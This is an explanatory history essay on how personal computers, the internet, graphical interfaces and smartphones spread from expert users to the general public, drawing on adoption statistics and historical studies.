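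Techies have a higher *v* because they can write their own programs and enjoy experimenting. If the price is about to fall from $3,000 to $2,000, a hobbyist who values a year of tinkering at $1,500 should buy now, while an office manager who would get only $100 of use from the bare machine should wait. In this model, experts adopt first because they lose more by waiting. They don't need to be better at predicting which system will win, and they sometimes end up with an "orphan", a system that software companies have abandoned.

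The researchers then used quarterly counts of advertising pages in *Byte* in place of missing sales figures, covering CP/M from 1978 to 1986 and MS-DOS from 1981 to 1986.

| Average pages per quarter | CP/M | MS-DOS |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Software | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Peripherals, such as printers | 3.6 | 22.1 |

For each page of computer advertising, there were about 1.6 pages of software advertising for CP/M and 2.1 for MS-DOS. With MS-DOS, an extra page of software advertising in one quarter was followed by about half a page of extra computer advertising in the next, but extra computer advertising didn't predict more software advertising. With CP/M, each predicted the other. This is what the researchers expected if CP/M's early users bought machines partly to program them, and MS-DOS's later users waited for software.

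The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because advertising is an indirect measure of sales, the MS-DOS data cover only 22 quarters, and software companies may have advertised early because they expected IBM to sell many computers. But the evidence is consistent with the wider history. In July 1982 *Byte* spent 26 pages comparing the 16-bit version of CP/M with MS-DOS, and one computer maker wrote there that he had found more programs for CP/M. By 1984 MS-DOS had about 11,000 programs, and by 1985 a large share of the people who had owned personal computers in 1981 had a computer that was no longer supported.

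Homebrew's leader, Lee Felsenstein, had made a similar mistake earlier. He argued that machines using the Altair's type of slot had reached "critical mass" and would drive out their rivals because their users had built up so much software. The hobbyists were right that people would want small computers, but the Apple II and the other two ready-made computers of 1977 soon outsold the machines with Altair-type slots.

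### From 8 per cent of homes to half

The Census Bureau began asking about home computers in 1984. Newburger (2001), in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*, gives the share of households that had one:

| Year | Years since the Altair | Households with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 1989 | 14 | 15.0% |
| 1993 | 18 | 22.8% |
| 1997 | 22 | 36.6% |
| 1998 | 23 | 42.1% |
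| 2000 | 25 | 51.0% |

Personal computers took 25 years to go from the first hobby kits to half of homes. The share of homes with one grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year in the late 1980s and by nearly 5 a year between 1997 and 2000. By then computers were cheaper, had graphical interfaces that made them easier to use, and gave access to the internet. In 1997 fewer than half of the households with a computer had someone using the internet at home, but by 2000 more than four in five did. Many later buyers therefore bought something that the hobbyists of 1975 didn't have.

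Dixon's ten-year rule fits homes poorly, since fewer than one household in ten had a computer after nine years. It fits offices better, and they are the fairer test because Dixon was predicting what people would do during the working week. Gandal and colleagues describe the main users of personal computers as technically sophisticated users in 1981 and general-purpose users by 1985.

Income and education mattered, as they had for hybrid corn. In 2000, 88 per cent of families with incomes of $75,000 or more had a computer, against 28 per cent of those with less than $25,000. Household figures don't include computer use outside the home. About 23 per cent of school-age children had access to a computer only at school, where someone else decided whether to adopt computers.

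Experienced users still helped computers spread at this late stage. Using data on 110,000 US households in 1997, Goolsbee and Klenow (2002), in *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers*, found that people were more likely to buy a first computer when more of the people around them owned one. This held when they compared areas with high and low ownership, and when they compared people with many and few computer owners among their friends and family. Both comparisons controlled for many individual characteristics.

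Neighbours often resemble one another, and an area with good computer shops might have both many owners and many new buyers. Goolsbee and Klenow concluded from further tests that hidden similarities between people or features of the area probably didn't explain the pattern. They also found that experienced and intensive users were the ones who influenced other people's purchases, while owners who rarely used their computers had little effect.

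This resembles the Iowa farmers' reliance on their neighbours, and it suggests that skilled users can help a platform spread by showing beginners what to buy and what to do when something breaks. But most experienced users in 1997 had not been hobbyists in 1975. More than a third of households had a computer by then, and someone who had used a spreadsheet at work for years could be the local expert without having written a program.

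### Users the hobbyist story leaves out

In *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018), the historian Joy Lisi Rankin challenges the idea that computing reached ordinary people through hobbyists. Students were using shared computers years before anyone could buy an Altair. In 1964 John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, two mathematics professors at Dartmouth College, introduced BASIC together with a time-sharing system, in which one central computer divides its time among many terminals. They wanted all students, including those in the humanities, to be able to use it. At the University of Illinois, a teaching system called PLATO also gave students access to shared computers in the 1960s, and its users later exchanged messages and played games together.

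Rankin's examples show that people without technical training could use computers, and enjoy them, if someone else looked after the machine. Experts still built the systems, and students could use them because a university paid for the terminals. The examples are consistent with experts being the first to *own* personal computers, but they contradict the stronger claim that the public had to wait for hobbyists to discover what computers were good for.

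The hobbyists also owed a good deal to these shared systems. The notice for the first Homebrew meeting invited people buying time on a time-sharing service as well as people building their own machines. Gates and Allen learned to program on a time-sharing terminal at their school. They chose BASIC for the Altair because hobbyists would want to run the many programs, especially games, already written in it. The first microcomputer owners were partly trying to get at home what students already had through a terminal.

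Laine Nooney's *The Apple II Age* (2023) argues that investors, software publishers and magazines worked hard to persuade people that they needed a computer, often before it was clear what most of them would do with it. The book therefore questions the story that the public recognised the value of what hobbyists had made. It follows the Apple II market through five programs: VisiCalc, an adventure game, a tool for copying protected disks, an educational game, and a program for printing cards and banners.

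In 1984, 59 per cent of adults who used a computer at home said they were learning how to use it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. Many families apparently bought a computer first and looked for a use later. Accountants were the main exception, because VisiCalc solved a problem they already had.

Part of the hobbyist story is still true despite both challenges. People with technical skill did buy microcomputers first, and they supplied working memory, cheap storage, an operating system and the practice of leaving slots open for other companies' products, which IBM later copied. Someone watching Homebrew in 1975 could reasonably have concluded that small computers would improve quickly, but would have had little chance of guessing that accountants would be among the next important buyers or that IBM would set the standard.

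## The internet and the web: from research laboratories to the public

Many Americans who bought a first home computer in the late 1990s wanted it for the internet. The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which researchers had used since 1969, and few people outside research used either network until the early 1990s. The share of American adults online then rose from 14 per cent in 1995 to 52 per cent in 2000. The first users had built much of the network themselves, but the timing of this rise depended largely on telephone prices, government rules and other things they didn't control.

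### Email on the ARPANET

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, paid for the ARPANET. The historian Janet Abbate told the American Historical Association that the network's purpose was to connect the agency's civilian researchers at different universities. Computers were scarce and expensive, so ARPA wanted a researcher in one city to be able to run programs on a machine in another.

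The first users had to be experts because the network was unfinished. Its sites had many different kinds of computer, and a loose group of researchers and students had to write the software that let the machines exchange data. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The Internet*, any member could propose a feature by circulating a "Request for Comments", and after discussion and trials the group would adopt, change or abandon it by consensus.

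These builders expected to use the network mainly to log in to distant computers, with a program called Telnet, and to copy files. *Digital Media Sharing and Everyday Life* quotes Les Earnest, a computer scientist at Stanford, who was surprised by "the way the use of email took off", as were others who had helped to start it. Users of the same time-sharing computer were already leaving one another messages in the 1960s, and the Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) lists email as one rationale for the ARPANET in October 1967. But few of the builders thought email would matter as much as mathematics or graphics.

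Ray Tomlinson created network email in 1971 while working as an engineer at BBN, the company that ran the network. He combined two of his own programs, one that left messages for other users of the same computer and one that copied files between computers. He put an @ sign between the user's name and the computer's name, which gave every mailbox a unique address. According to *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019), BBN included the program in the 1972 release of Tenex, an operating system that it gave to ARPA sites for free. Tenex soon became the most common system on the network, so many researchers got email without having to look for it.

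Early email was hard to read. *Email History* (Hafner and Lyon, 2009) describes messages running together on the screen or printout with nothing to separate them. There was no reply command, so answering meant starting a new message. Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computer science office, wrote his own program to manage his inbox. John Vittal at the University of Southern California wrote the most popular mail program of the mid-1970s, and in 1975 he added a command that filled in the recipient and title of a reply. Both men fit von Hippel's description of lead users because they had too much email years before most people used it, and they could write software to manage it.

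Some people took up email partly because the people they worked for used it. ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, adopted it early and soon had most of his managers using it with one another and with the agency's contractors. Researchers who depended on ARPA's money therefore had a good reason to read email, whether or not they liked it.

According to Hafner and Lyon, a study Lukasik commissioned in 1973 found that email made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic. Other writers often repeat the figure, but the evidence for it is thin. The historian Haigh asked colleagues for the source in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?* (2020), but nobody could produce the study. One of them found an article in which Lukasik attributed the figure to a 1974 study by MITRE, a research contractor. Three early network engineers told Haigh that email probably did make up most of the bytes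 by the end of 1973, though perhaps not most of the packets, the small units into which the network divided data. In *questions on arpanet* (2004), one of the three, Dave Crocker, had recalled hearing that Telnet dominated the traffic.

Both recollections could be right. Suppose Telnet sends each character of a 40-character command in its own packet, while a 400-character email fits into four packets. The email then has ten times as many characters as the command but uses a tenth as many packets. The evidence that email use had spread widely among the experts is better. J. C. R. Licklider and Albert Vezza wrote in 1978 that by the fall of 1973 almost everyone who had worked on the ARPANET had discovered how convenient email was.

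An observer in 1973 could have learned from these users that people wanted networks mainly to reach other people. But the public took much longer than ten years to follow. Pew Research Center describes a 1983 survey in which 10 per cent of American adults had a home computer, and 14 per cent of those, or 1.4 per cent of all adults, used it to send and receive information over telephone lines. Only 23 per cent of the computer owners thought exchanging messages from home would be very useful, and 45 per cent thought it would not be very useful. These owners were early adopters too, but unlike the ARPANET researchers, they had hardly anyone to write to.

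### Physicists and the first web servers

During the 1980s the ARPANET gave way to the internet, which joined many networks through shared rules, or protocols, called TCP/IP. The public barely noticed. Before 1988 the *New York Times* had mentioned the internet only once, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*. In the fall of 1990 the internet connected just 313,000 computers (Campbell-Kelly, *The Internet*, 2014). Finding a document on one of them still took skill, because users had to know which computer held it and which commands would fetch it.

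In March 1989, Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed a system for linking documents on different computers. *The web turns 25* (Shirvell, 2014) treats that date as the web's birthday. The person writing a document, or the software, handled the address for each link, so the reader only had to select it.

The web's first important use outside CERN was a library catalogue. Paul Kunz, a physicist at the Stanford laboratory SLAC, learned about the web from Berners-Lee in September 1991. He and Louise Addis of the SLAC library realised that it could make SPIRES, a heavily used database of physics papers, easier for physicists to use. SLAC's *Early Web Chronology and Documents (1991-1994)* records that the laboratory's server, the first outside Europe, began working on 12 December 1991. The next month, Berners-Lee ended a demonstration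 to physicists in France by connecting to it, and the audience went home and told their colleagues. According to the laboratory, he later called its site the web's "killer app".

With SPIRES on the web, physicists could search the database without learning to use SLAC's computer. In the fall of 1992 Tony Johnson, another SLAC physicist, released MidasWWW, a browser that could also display papers in the format laboratories used for printing. The library then began converting authors' files to that format, so readers could see a whole paper on the screen, with its equations and often its figures, without processing the files themselves.

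Even among physicists, the web didn't take over at once. In August 1993, 20 months after the server started, SPIRES was receiving about 38,000 queries a month, of which 15,000 came through the web and the other 61 per cent by older routes.

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois released another browser, Mosaic, in February 1993. It had many of MidasWWW's features, but a large organisation supported it. Users could move between pages by clicking and see pictures and text on the same page. The first version ran on Unix workstations, which were common in laboratories but rare in homes. Versions for Windows and the Macintosh followed later that year. After that, the hardest part for a beginner was getting connected. Microsoft made this easier by building TCP/IP into Windows 95.

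### Commercial access and cheap telephone calls

A good browser was of little use to people who weren't allowed on the network. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, ran the main long-distance network of the US internet, and its rules largely restricted traffic to research and education. In *AUP (Acceptable Use Policy)*, Shah (2002) explains that legislation in 1992 led the NSF to allow commercial use. The agency shut down its network in 1995 and left long-distance traffic to private companies.

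*Commercialization of the Internet* (Greenstein, 2000) examines why this transfer went so smoothly. An economist in 1992 had good reason to expect trouble. University computer centres ran small operations, often with student staff, and didn't regularly collect money from their users. Government-funded technologies also often fail commercially. The supersonic airliner, for example, met its engineering targets but could cover its operating costs on only a few routes.

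Internet access was an easy business to start. Universities typically had a modem pool, a bank of modems that students could dial into from their own computers. An entrepreneur could buy the same equipment, set it up the same way and add billing software. Many founders of internet service providers had used the technology as students. Others had run bulletin boards, small dial-up services where computer hobbyists exchanged files and messages. According to a review in Reason, bulletin board operators needed relatively little extra money or expertise to switch to providing internet access.

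American telephone pricing also helped. Local calls were usually free, but calls over more than about 30 miles were charged by the minute, so customers wanted a provider nearby. Greenstein found that several hundred customers could support a provider in a single location. For example, 300 customers paying $20 a month would bring in $6,000 a month for equipment, staff and a connection to the wider internet. Federal regulators also kept providers' costs down by exempting them from the access fees that competing telephone companies paid.

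The number of providers in Greenstein's data rose from just over 3,200 in the fall of 1996 to nearly 6,000 two years later. By 1998 more than 92 per cent of Americans could reach at least seven of them with a local call. Many people already had a home computer, the other expensive item.

Expert users had contributed the software, the modem pool and many of the entrepreneurs, but they had not arranged free local calls. The web arrived just as the NSF opened the network. The NSF had not planned this timing, which Greenstein calls lucky. He also argues that nobody could have forecast the commercial uses from what people did on the internet before 1992.

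The public sometimes adopted a network without waiting for experts to try it first. In the early 1980s France's telephone company began giving customers a free terminal, the Minitel, in place of a printed directory. They could use it to look up numbers, buy train tickets, shop, bank and exchange messages. According to BBVA OpenMind, it eventually reached nearly half of the French population. Engineers designed the Minitel, but its first large group of users were ordinary telephone customers. In this respect it resembled the student time-sharing systems at Dartmouth and Illinois.

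### Americans online from 1995 to 2000

Pew Research Center's surveys show how quickly Americans went online once they could buy access. *The Internet Circa 1998* (Fox, 2007) provides the figures for 1996 to 1998, and Pew Research Center's *Internet use* provides the figure for 2000.

| Year | Share of US adults online |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% |
| 1996 | 23% |
| 1997 | 36% |
| 1998 | 41% |
| 2000 | 52% |

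The surveys measure slightly different things. The 1995 figure is for adults with access, and the 2000 figure averages surveys from the whole year. But differences in the questions are too small to explain a rise of nearly eight percentage points a year. Pew Research Center (2001) reported that 58 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women had access by the end of 2000.

In 1995, 42 per cent of adults had never heard of the internet, and another 21 per cent knew little more than that it involved computers. Many people who did know about it were in no hurry to use it. In 1998, 57 per cent of non-users said they didn't worry at all about missing out.

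Whether this history supports Dixon's ten-year rule depends on the starting date. ARPANET researchers were using email heavily by 1973, but ten years later only a tiny share of the public was exchanging messages by computer. Physicists began using the web in 1991 and 1992, and about half of American adults were online by 2000. The rule would therefore have produced a much better forecast from the physicists' use of the web than from the researchers' use of email, although both groups were experts.

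### Did students bring the internet home?

Universities were an intermediate step between researchers and the public because they gave internet access to many students who had no special interest in computers. *The (Teaching) Role of Universities in the Diffusion of the Internet* (Goldfarb, 2004) tests whether these students kept using the internet after they left university and passed it on to the people they lived with.

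He used a Census Bureau survey of 142,667 people from September 2001. It didn't record when people had studied, so he counted anyone born between 1971 and 1979 with some higher education as a mid-1990s student. They had all been between 18 and 22 at some point from 1993 to 1997.

Because young and educated people used the internet more anyway, Goldfarb tested whether higher education made a bigger difference for this age group than for others, after allowing for income, occupation, industry and other characteristics. In his main model, higher education raised the chance of using the internet by about 23 percentage points in general, and by another 2.6 points for people who had studied in the mid-1990s. The extra effect was between 2 and 5 points in other versions of the model.

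People who lived with a former student from those years were also 2.6 points more likely to be online. In one version of the model, the estimated household effect is much larger, about 15 points, but living with anyone in the group born in the 1970s lowers internet use by 21 points and living with anyone who has higher education raises it by 9. The three effects add up to only about 3 or 4 points.

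Goldfarb checked whether the former students and their families simply liked computers by running the same analysis for word processing, spreadsheets, computer games and household accounts. He found no significant effect on any of them. He also found that former students gained mainly from online communication, possibly because they had friends from university to write to. For the people they lived with, the evidence suggested instead that getting started was easier. A household member might have set up the connection or explained how it worked, but the survey can't show which.

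It also can't show who taught whom, and it misses anyone who set up a parent's computer and then moved out. A Canadian survey that followed the same people over several years identified students more accurately and found a larger effect, of about 8 points. But only about 160 of its 5,519 participants had been students between 1995 and 1997, and it dropped anyone who moved house. Goldfarb published a later version of the research in 2006, and *Universities diffused internet technology in mid-1990s* (2006), a University of Toronto press release, reports that in low-income households, being related to a mid-1990s student raised a person's chance of adopting the internet by more than half.

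These effects are probably real, but they account for little of the internet's spread by 2001. Former students made up 6.4 per cent of the people in the American survey, and those living with them another 4.7 per cent. If each group was 2.6 points more likely to be online, together they added about 0.3 percentage points to overall use, which was 54 per cent. The students may have mattered more a few years earlier, when fewer people had another way to learn, and they may also have influenced friends and colleagues.

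Many of these students hadn't chosen to be early adopters. Goldfarb notes that universities often forced them to use the internet. Their example suggests that people can become useful teachers of a technology even if they didn't choose to try it.

### Usenet after September 1993

Usenet was a collection of discussion groups that began in 1979 among users of the Unix operating system. Experienced users taught newcomers "netiquette", the informal rules about how to behave. Staying on topic had a practical purpose because people were downloading messages over slow and expensive telephone connections (Common Dreams, 2017).

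New university students arrived on Usenet every September, broke the rules for a few weeks and gradually learned them. In 1993 and 1994 commercial online services began giving their members access as well, and beginners arrived all year round. Veterans came to call September 1993 the September that never ended. The rules worked only as long as there were enough experienced users to teach each new arrival, so the veterans had reason to complain, even if they can sound like the "priesthood" that Backus described among programmers in the 1950s.

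Commercial messages added to the strain. In 1994 two lawyers, Canter and Siegel, advertised a $99 immigration service in more than 6,000 Usenet groups at once. According to Living Internet's *Usenet Commercialism History*, people had previously used Usenet only for non-commercial purposes. The lawyers could ignore this custom because the software didn't enforce it.

### What remained of the experts' network

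The experts' technical choices lasted better than their etiquette, partly because every new user's software depended on those choices. To join the internet, a network only had to use its basic protocol, and the network's operators could otherwise choose their own equipment and methods. Engineers still develop internet standards through Requests for Comments, and email addresses still have Tomlinson's @ sign.

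In *Inventing the Internet*, Abbate (1999) traces some of these choices to the people who made them. ARPA's military sponsors valued survivability, flexibility and performance over low cost, simplicity or consumer appeal. The academic scientists who built the networks preferred open exchange and decentralised authority. Abbate credits much of the internet's success to users' freedom to adapt it to their own purposes, as ARPANET researchers did with email.

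The same openness caused trouble when the public joined. The 1982 standard for sending email between computers didn't require proof that the sender's address was genuine. That was a small risk among researchers who mostly knew one another or could complain to a colleague's laboratory. On a public network, the lack of proof made forged messages easy to send, and engineers later had to add checks to a system that millions of people were already using. *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022) connects the internet's wider accountability problems to early decisions about how to measure, manage and charge for shared computers.

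The experts' habits also spread unevenly. The public took up email, which the ARPANET's builders had treated as a minor use, but using Telnet to log in to distant computers, which the builders had expected to be a main use, remained largely confined to specialists.

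## Graphical interfaces and touchscreen phones: when experts held back

In the early 1980s, most owners of personal computers controlled them by typing commands, as Telnet users did with distant computers. In a command-line interface, the user has to remember instructions such as `copy first.txt second.txt` and type them at a prompt. A graphical interface shows files and programs as pictures that the user selects with a pointer. Many skilled command-line users doubted that pictures suited serious work, much as programmers in the 1950s had doubted compilers. In 2007, some people who relied on phones with small physical keyboards had similar doubts about a phone without one. The public adopted both technologies anyway, although several of the experts' objections were correct.

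### From the Xerox Alto to the Macintosh

Xerox, the photocopier company, opened a research centre in Palo Alto, California, in 1970. Robert Taylor, who had helped start the ARPANET, recruited many of its computer scientists from the researchers ARPA had funded. According to IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We’re Still Living in the Xerox Alto’s World*, these recruits already shared a vision of computing that was interactive, networked, graphical and personal. In 1972 they began work on the Alto, a desktop computer with a mouse and a screen that could show a full sheet of paper. Kent State University's *Xerox PARC Alto (1972)* describes its now-familiar icons, folders and documents. The researchers used the Alto, which Xerox paid for, in their own work, so they were lead users in von Hippel's sense.

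Graphical screens needed a lot of memory, which was expensive. A text screen with 25 lines of 80 characters needs about 2,000 bytes, one for each character, but a graphical screen needs memory for every dot. Xerox developed the Star, an office computer it began selling in 1981, from the Alto. In an article reproduced on GUIdebook, the Star's designers wrote that the screen took up 50K of memory on the Alto and 100K on the Star (1K is about a thousand bytes). On an Alto with 128K, the screen used nearly two-fifths of the memory.

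Apple's engineers saw the Alto's software on visits to Xerox in 1979. In January 1984 Apple released the Macintosh, which had a mouse, icons and menus, for about $2,500. It had 128K of memory, and its small black-and-white screen used about 22K of that.

### What reviewers disliked about the Macintosh

Critics called the Macintosh an "expensive gimmick" and admirers called it the liberator of the masses, according to Byte's *The Apple Macintosh Computer* (1984). Most specific complaints were about memory, the keyboard and mouse, programming, and whether the machine was more than a toy.

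The complaint about the Macintosh's memory was right. Pournelle (1984) reported in *Computing at Chaos Manor*, his column for Byte, that loading Microsoft's BASIC left only 14K for the user's program, or up to 29K with an undocumented trick. The single disk drive was slow, and copying a disk meant swapping disks in and out. Jonathan and Andrew Seybold, who published an industry newsletter, also worried that the machine "may be under-configured", with too little hardware for its software. Apple began selling a 512K model later in 1984.

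Pournelle also disliked the keyboard, which had no arrow keys. A typist had to reach for the mouse to move the cursor back one letter. Apple added arrow keys in 1986. John Dvorak went further in the *San Francisco Examiner*, writing that there was "no evidence that people want to use" a mouse. His review is one of several in Fortune's *Jan 1984: How Critics Reviewed the Mac* (2009). Few people outside laboratories had tried a mouse by then, so he had a point about the lack of evidence, but it was only weak evidence that people didn't want one.

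Programmers had a more fundamental objection. The Macintosh didn't come with BASIC, as earlier home computers usually had. Mansfield (1984), an editor at the magazine *Compute!*, called the spirit of the machine "a rejection of programming itself". He compared it to a streetcar, which can only go where someone has laid tracks. Users could do only what existing software allowed, which at the time was word processing, spreadsheets and painting. The Macintosh also lacked the open slots that had let hobbyists extend the Altair and the Apple II. Apple offered discounts and support only to people already in the software business, and Pournelle concluded that the company had "told the hobbyists to drop dead".

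This described the product accurately but was a poor guide to who would buy it. Most people did not want to write programs, and Mansfield accepted that the Macintosh would suit them. He predicted only that people who enjoyed computing would soon find the menus and the mouse tiresome.

Experienced users disagreed about whether the Macintosh was a toy. Pournelle wrote that many experienced hackers thought it a "ridiculously priced Etch-A-Sketch". About as many thought it was wonderful, although he noticed that they did nothing useful with it and seemed to love the idea more than the machine. Beginners reacted differently. He described a typical businessman who took his Macintosh home and then couldn't get near it, because his wife and children, who had previously hated computers, had taken it over. Mac History's *The Macintosh: The Many Facets of a Slightly Flawed Gem* (2008) reproduces a Byte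 review that describes people with little or no experience doing useful work within minutes. They called the machine "amazing" and "fun", and the reviewer wondered whether anyone could add "powerful".

In the first months the answer was mostly no, because there was so little software. Microsoft had to recall its spreadsheet, Multiplan, and Pournelle's copy crashed at the slightest mistake and lost all his work. An article in the July 1984 issue of Creative Computing described the Macintosh as embodying a promise that software could be easy to use and still as powerful as any other. Sceptics were right that Apple hadn't yet kept that promise.

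These reviews don't show that experts as a group rejected the Macintosh. Mansfield himself complained that the press had praised it almost unanimously. Erik Sandberg-Diment criticised the small screen and missing number pad in the *New York Times*, but Smithsonian Magazine's *What Reviewers Said About the First Mac When It Debuted* reports that he thought the display and ease of use mattered far more.

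### Was the mouse slower?

Users of command lines often argued that pointing wasted time. On AskTog, the website of the former Apple interface designer Bruce Tognazzini, reader David Winfrey listed the steps needed to choose a menu item, starting with leaving the keyboard and finding the mouse. Tognazzini replied that independent studies had repeatedly found Macintosh users more productive. Apple had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers also tested it.

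Whiteside and colleagues (1985) ran the broadest early test, reported in *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces*. They measured how well 76 people with varying computer experience performed on seven interfaces that used typed commands, menus or icons, and asked for their reactions. They found large differences between the seven, but the style of an interface was not related to performance or preference. People had trouble with feedback, help and finding their way around in all three styles.

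The experiment also found no necessary trade-off between ease of learning and ease of use. This counts against a common assumption among experts that an interface simple enough for beginners must get in the way of experienced users, and equally against the belief that icons make a system easy. The researchers thought that careful design mattered rather than interface style.

In *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, Margono and Shneiderman compared just two products, the Macintosh and the IBM PC with MS-DOS. Their 30 participants had never used either machine, and most had no computer experience. On each computer, they followed an instruction sheet to practise creating, copying, renaming and erasing a file twice, then did the same tasks from memory.

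| Average | Macintosh | IBM PC |
|---|---|---|
| First practice | 8.2 minutes | 9.37 minutes |
| Second practice | 4.8 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Test from memory | 4.80 minutes | 5.77 minutes |
| Errors in the test | 0.80 | 2.03 |

By the second practice, average times on the two machines differed by only 0.3 minutes. The gap grew to about a minute without the instructions, because people slowed down on the PC but not on the Macintosh. The Macintosh's advantage seems to have come largely from not having to remember commands, which would help someone who had typed them for years much less. The evidence on speed is fairly weak, since a difference this large could plausibly arise by chance, but the difference in errors is more convincing. Ten of the 30 beginners still preferred the PC.

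These results are compatible with those of Whiteside and colleagues, because one well-designed graphical product can beat one command-line product even if graphical interfaces are no better on average. A laboratory experiment for Lee's 1991 thesis, *The effects of using icons and direct manipulation interfaces*, helps to separate the effect of icons from that of direct manipulation (moving or changing an object on the screen instead of describing the change in a command). Lee assigned 48 people to four versions of an office task, with and without each feature. Direct manipulation made people faster, but there was no clear evidence that icons helped.

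None of these experiments tested what command-line experts did best, which was making the computer repeat work. Sheffield Hallam University's *GUI vs CLI* gives the example of changing the endings of many file names. Someone who takes five seconds to rename each file with a mouse needs nearly 17 minutes for 200 files, but a short script, or list of saved commands, can rename them all in seconds. The script also leaves a record of what it did, and the user can run it again.

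This objection has lasted. *Do Cloud Developers Prefer CLIs or Web Consoles?* (2022) found that developers who manage rented computing services mostly prefer command lines, although their preference varies by task. But experts also value graphical interfaces for some jobs. *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?* (2019) collected administrators' comments on software for managing firewalls, which control what traffic can enter a network. Of the 586 comments on the strengths of graphical interfaces, 124 were about getting a better understanding or overview of the firewall's settings. An administrator might therefore use a script to change a hundred rules and a graphical interface to check how they work together.

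### Windows 3.0

Pournelle expected that if the Macintosh succeeded, other companies would sell compatible machines everywhere, as they had with the IBM PC. Instead, Microsoft brought the graphical interface to the PCs people already had. Bill Gates had seen Visi On, a graphical system from VisiCalc's publisher, at a trade show in 1982, and Microsoft released the first version of Windows in November 1985. Windows 3.0, released in May 1990, was the first version to be a major success.

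Windows 3.0 showed programs as icons, while the previous version had listed their file names. It ran on top of MS-DOS, and users' existing programs still worked. On a PC with an Intel 80386 processor or better, it could run several MS-DOS programs at once, which gave even people committed to typing commands a reason to install it. They could also still type commands. IBM had similarly presented the PC as an addition to the mainframe.

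By 1990 memory was cheaper and there was more software, so several of the objections from 1984 no longer held. The objection about scripting didn't matter to most people, who rarely had 200 files to rename. As with the internet, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Windows 3.0 came out 18 years after work began on the Alto, but only six years after the Macintosh.

### The BlackBerry and the iPhone's missing keyboard

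In his 1984 editorial, Mansfield compared the wish for a simple computer to his own attitude to telephones. He wouldn't want a phone that could remember 50 numbers, record messages or locate him anywhere in the city, all of which smartphones now do.

Many of the first heavy smartphone users were executives, lawyers and officials who needed to answer email away from their desks. In the early 2000s, those in North America usually used a BlackBerry, a phone with a small thumb keyboard made by the Canadian company Research In Motion. Like the accountants who bought VisiCalc, they were experts in their own fields more than in computing. They were lead users because their need for mobile email later became general, but their employers often chose and paid for the phones.

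Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 with a touchscreen and no physical keyboard. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, had said in January that it wouldn't appeal to business customers because it lacked a keyboard, and that it wasn't a very good email machine. Microsoft sold software for rival phones, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but people who wrote long emails on phones with keyboards had good reason to agree. Being able to feel the keys made typing easier, and they had already practised using them.

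But a physical keyboard took up space even when the owner wasn't typing, while a touchscreen could show whatever controls a program needed. MacStories gives the example of games, which worked badly with smartphone buttons but became a multi-billion-dollar business on touchscreens. Professionals judged the iPhone by the task they knew best, but most later buyers also wanted a phone for many other things.

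### Jailbreaking and the App Store

Programmers had a different complaint about the iPhone. Shortly before it went on sale, Steve Jobs announced that they wouldn't be able to write new programs for it. O'Reilly's *Chapter 12. The App Store* describes their frustration that they couldn't program a pocket computer that had a processor, memory and a version of Apple's desktop operating system. Apple said it was protecting the stability of the phone and AT&T's network, and needed time to build a "sandbox" where outside programs could run without interfering with the phone's main functions.

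Some programmers didn't wait for Apple to allow outside software. According to Engadget (2018), a hacker called Nightwatch ran the first outside program on an iPhone on 19 July 2007, a few weeks after the launch. The program only displayed a greeting, but it showed that the phone could run software from outside Apple. Removing Apple's restrictions to install such software became known as jailbreaking.

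Apple's next major software update wiped out nearly all the unauthorised programs. In October, Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) reported that about two dozen programmers were working to bring them back. Jailbreaking took technical skill at first, but that month a group called the iPhone Dev Team released a public version with clear instructions. Owners who followed them got Installer.app, a basic shop for outside programs. Elmer-DeWitt's *Apple Set to Disable iPhone Apps — Again* (2007) reported that by November owners had been able to install dozens of programs, including a voice recorder and one that found the phone's location, and that Apple was about to block them again.

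By then Apple had changed its policy. On 17 October Jobs wrote in an open letter that the company wanted outside programs on the iPhone and would release a kit for developers early the next year. The App Store opened in July 2008. iMore's *App Store Year Zero* credits the change in policy to unauthorised programs and to dissatisfaction with web apps, which ran in the phone's browser and were what Apple first offered developers. The timing fits, but it can't show how much the jailbreakers mattered, since Apple had other reasons to want more software and had never permanently ruled out outside programs.

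The jailbreakers showed which kinds of program were possible and that some owners would go to a lot of trouble to get them. They resembled the Homebrew hobbyists who supplied what the Altair lacked, except that Apple kept shutting them out. Apple's official store didn't satisfy all of them. Within days of the developer kit's release in March 2008, hackers had unlocked the new software that came with it so that people could keep installing programs Apple hadn't approved, according to TechRadar's *Hackers jailbreak iPhone SDK*. Most owners didn't need to jailbreak their phones once they could get programs from the App Store.

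### Smartphone ownership from 2011 to 2026

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives the share of US adults who owned a smartphone, starting with its first survey on the subject. These are some of the results:

| Survey | Adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% |
| January 2013 | 51% |
| April 2015 | 67% |
| November 2016 | 77% |
| February 2019 | 81% |
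| February 2021 | 85% |
| September 2023 | 90% |
| June 2026 | 91% |

Smartphone ownership grew by nearly eight percentage points a year between 2011 and 2016, about as fast as internet use had grown in the late 1990s. Ownership has stayed at 91 per cent since 2024. Pew changed from telephone surveys to web and mail surveys between 2021 and 2023, so the new method may account for some of the rise between those years.

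Half of adults had a smartphone five and a half years after the iPhone's release, while home computers took 25 years from the Altair to reach half of households. This comparison makes the smartphone's spread look more impressive than it was, because smartphones existed before the iPhone and 83 per cent of adults already had some kind of mobile phone in May 2011. For many of them, getting a smartphone just meant choosing a different model when they next replaced their phone.

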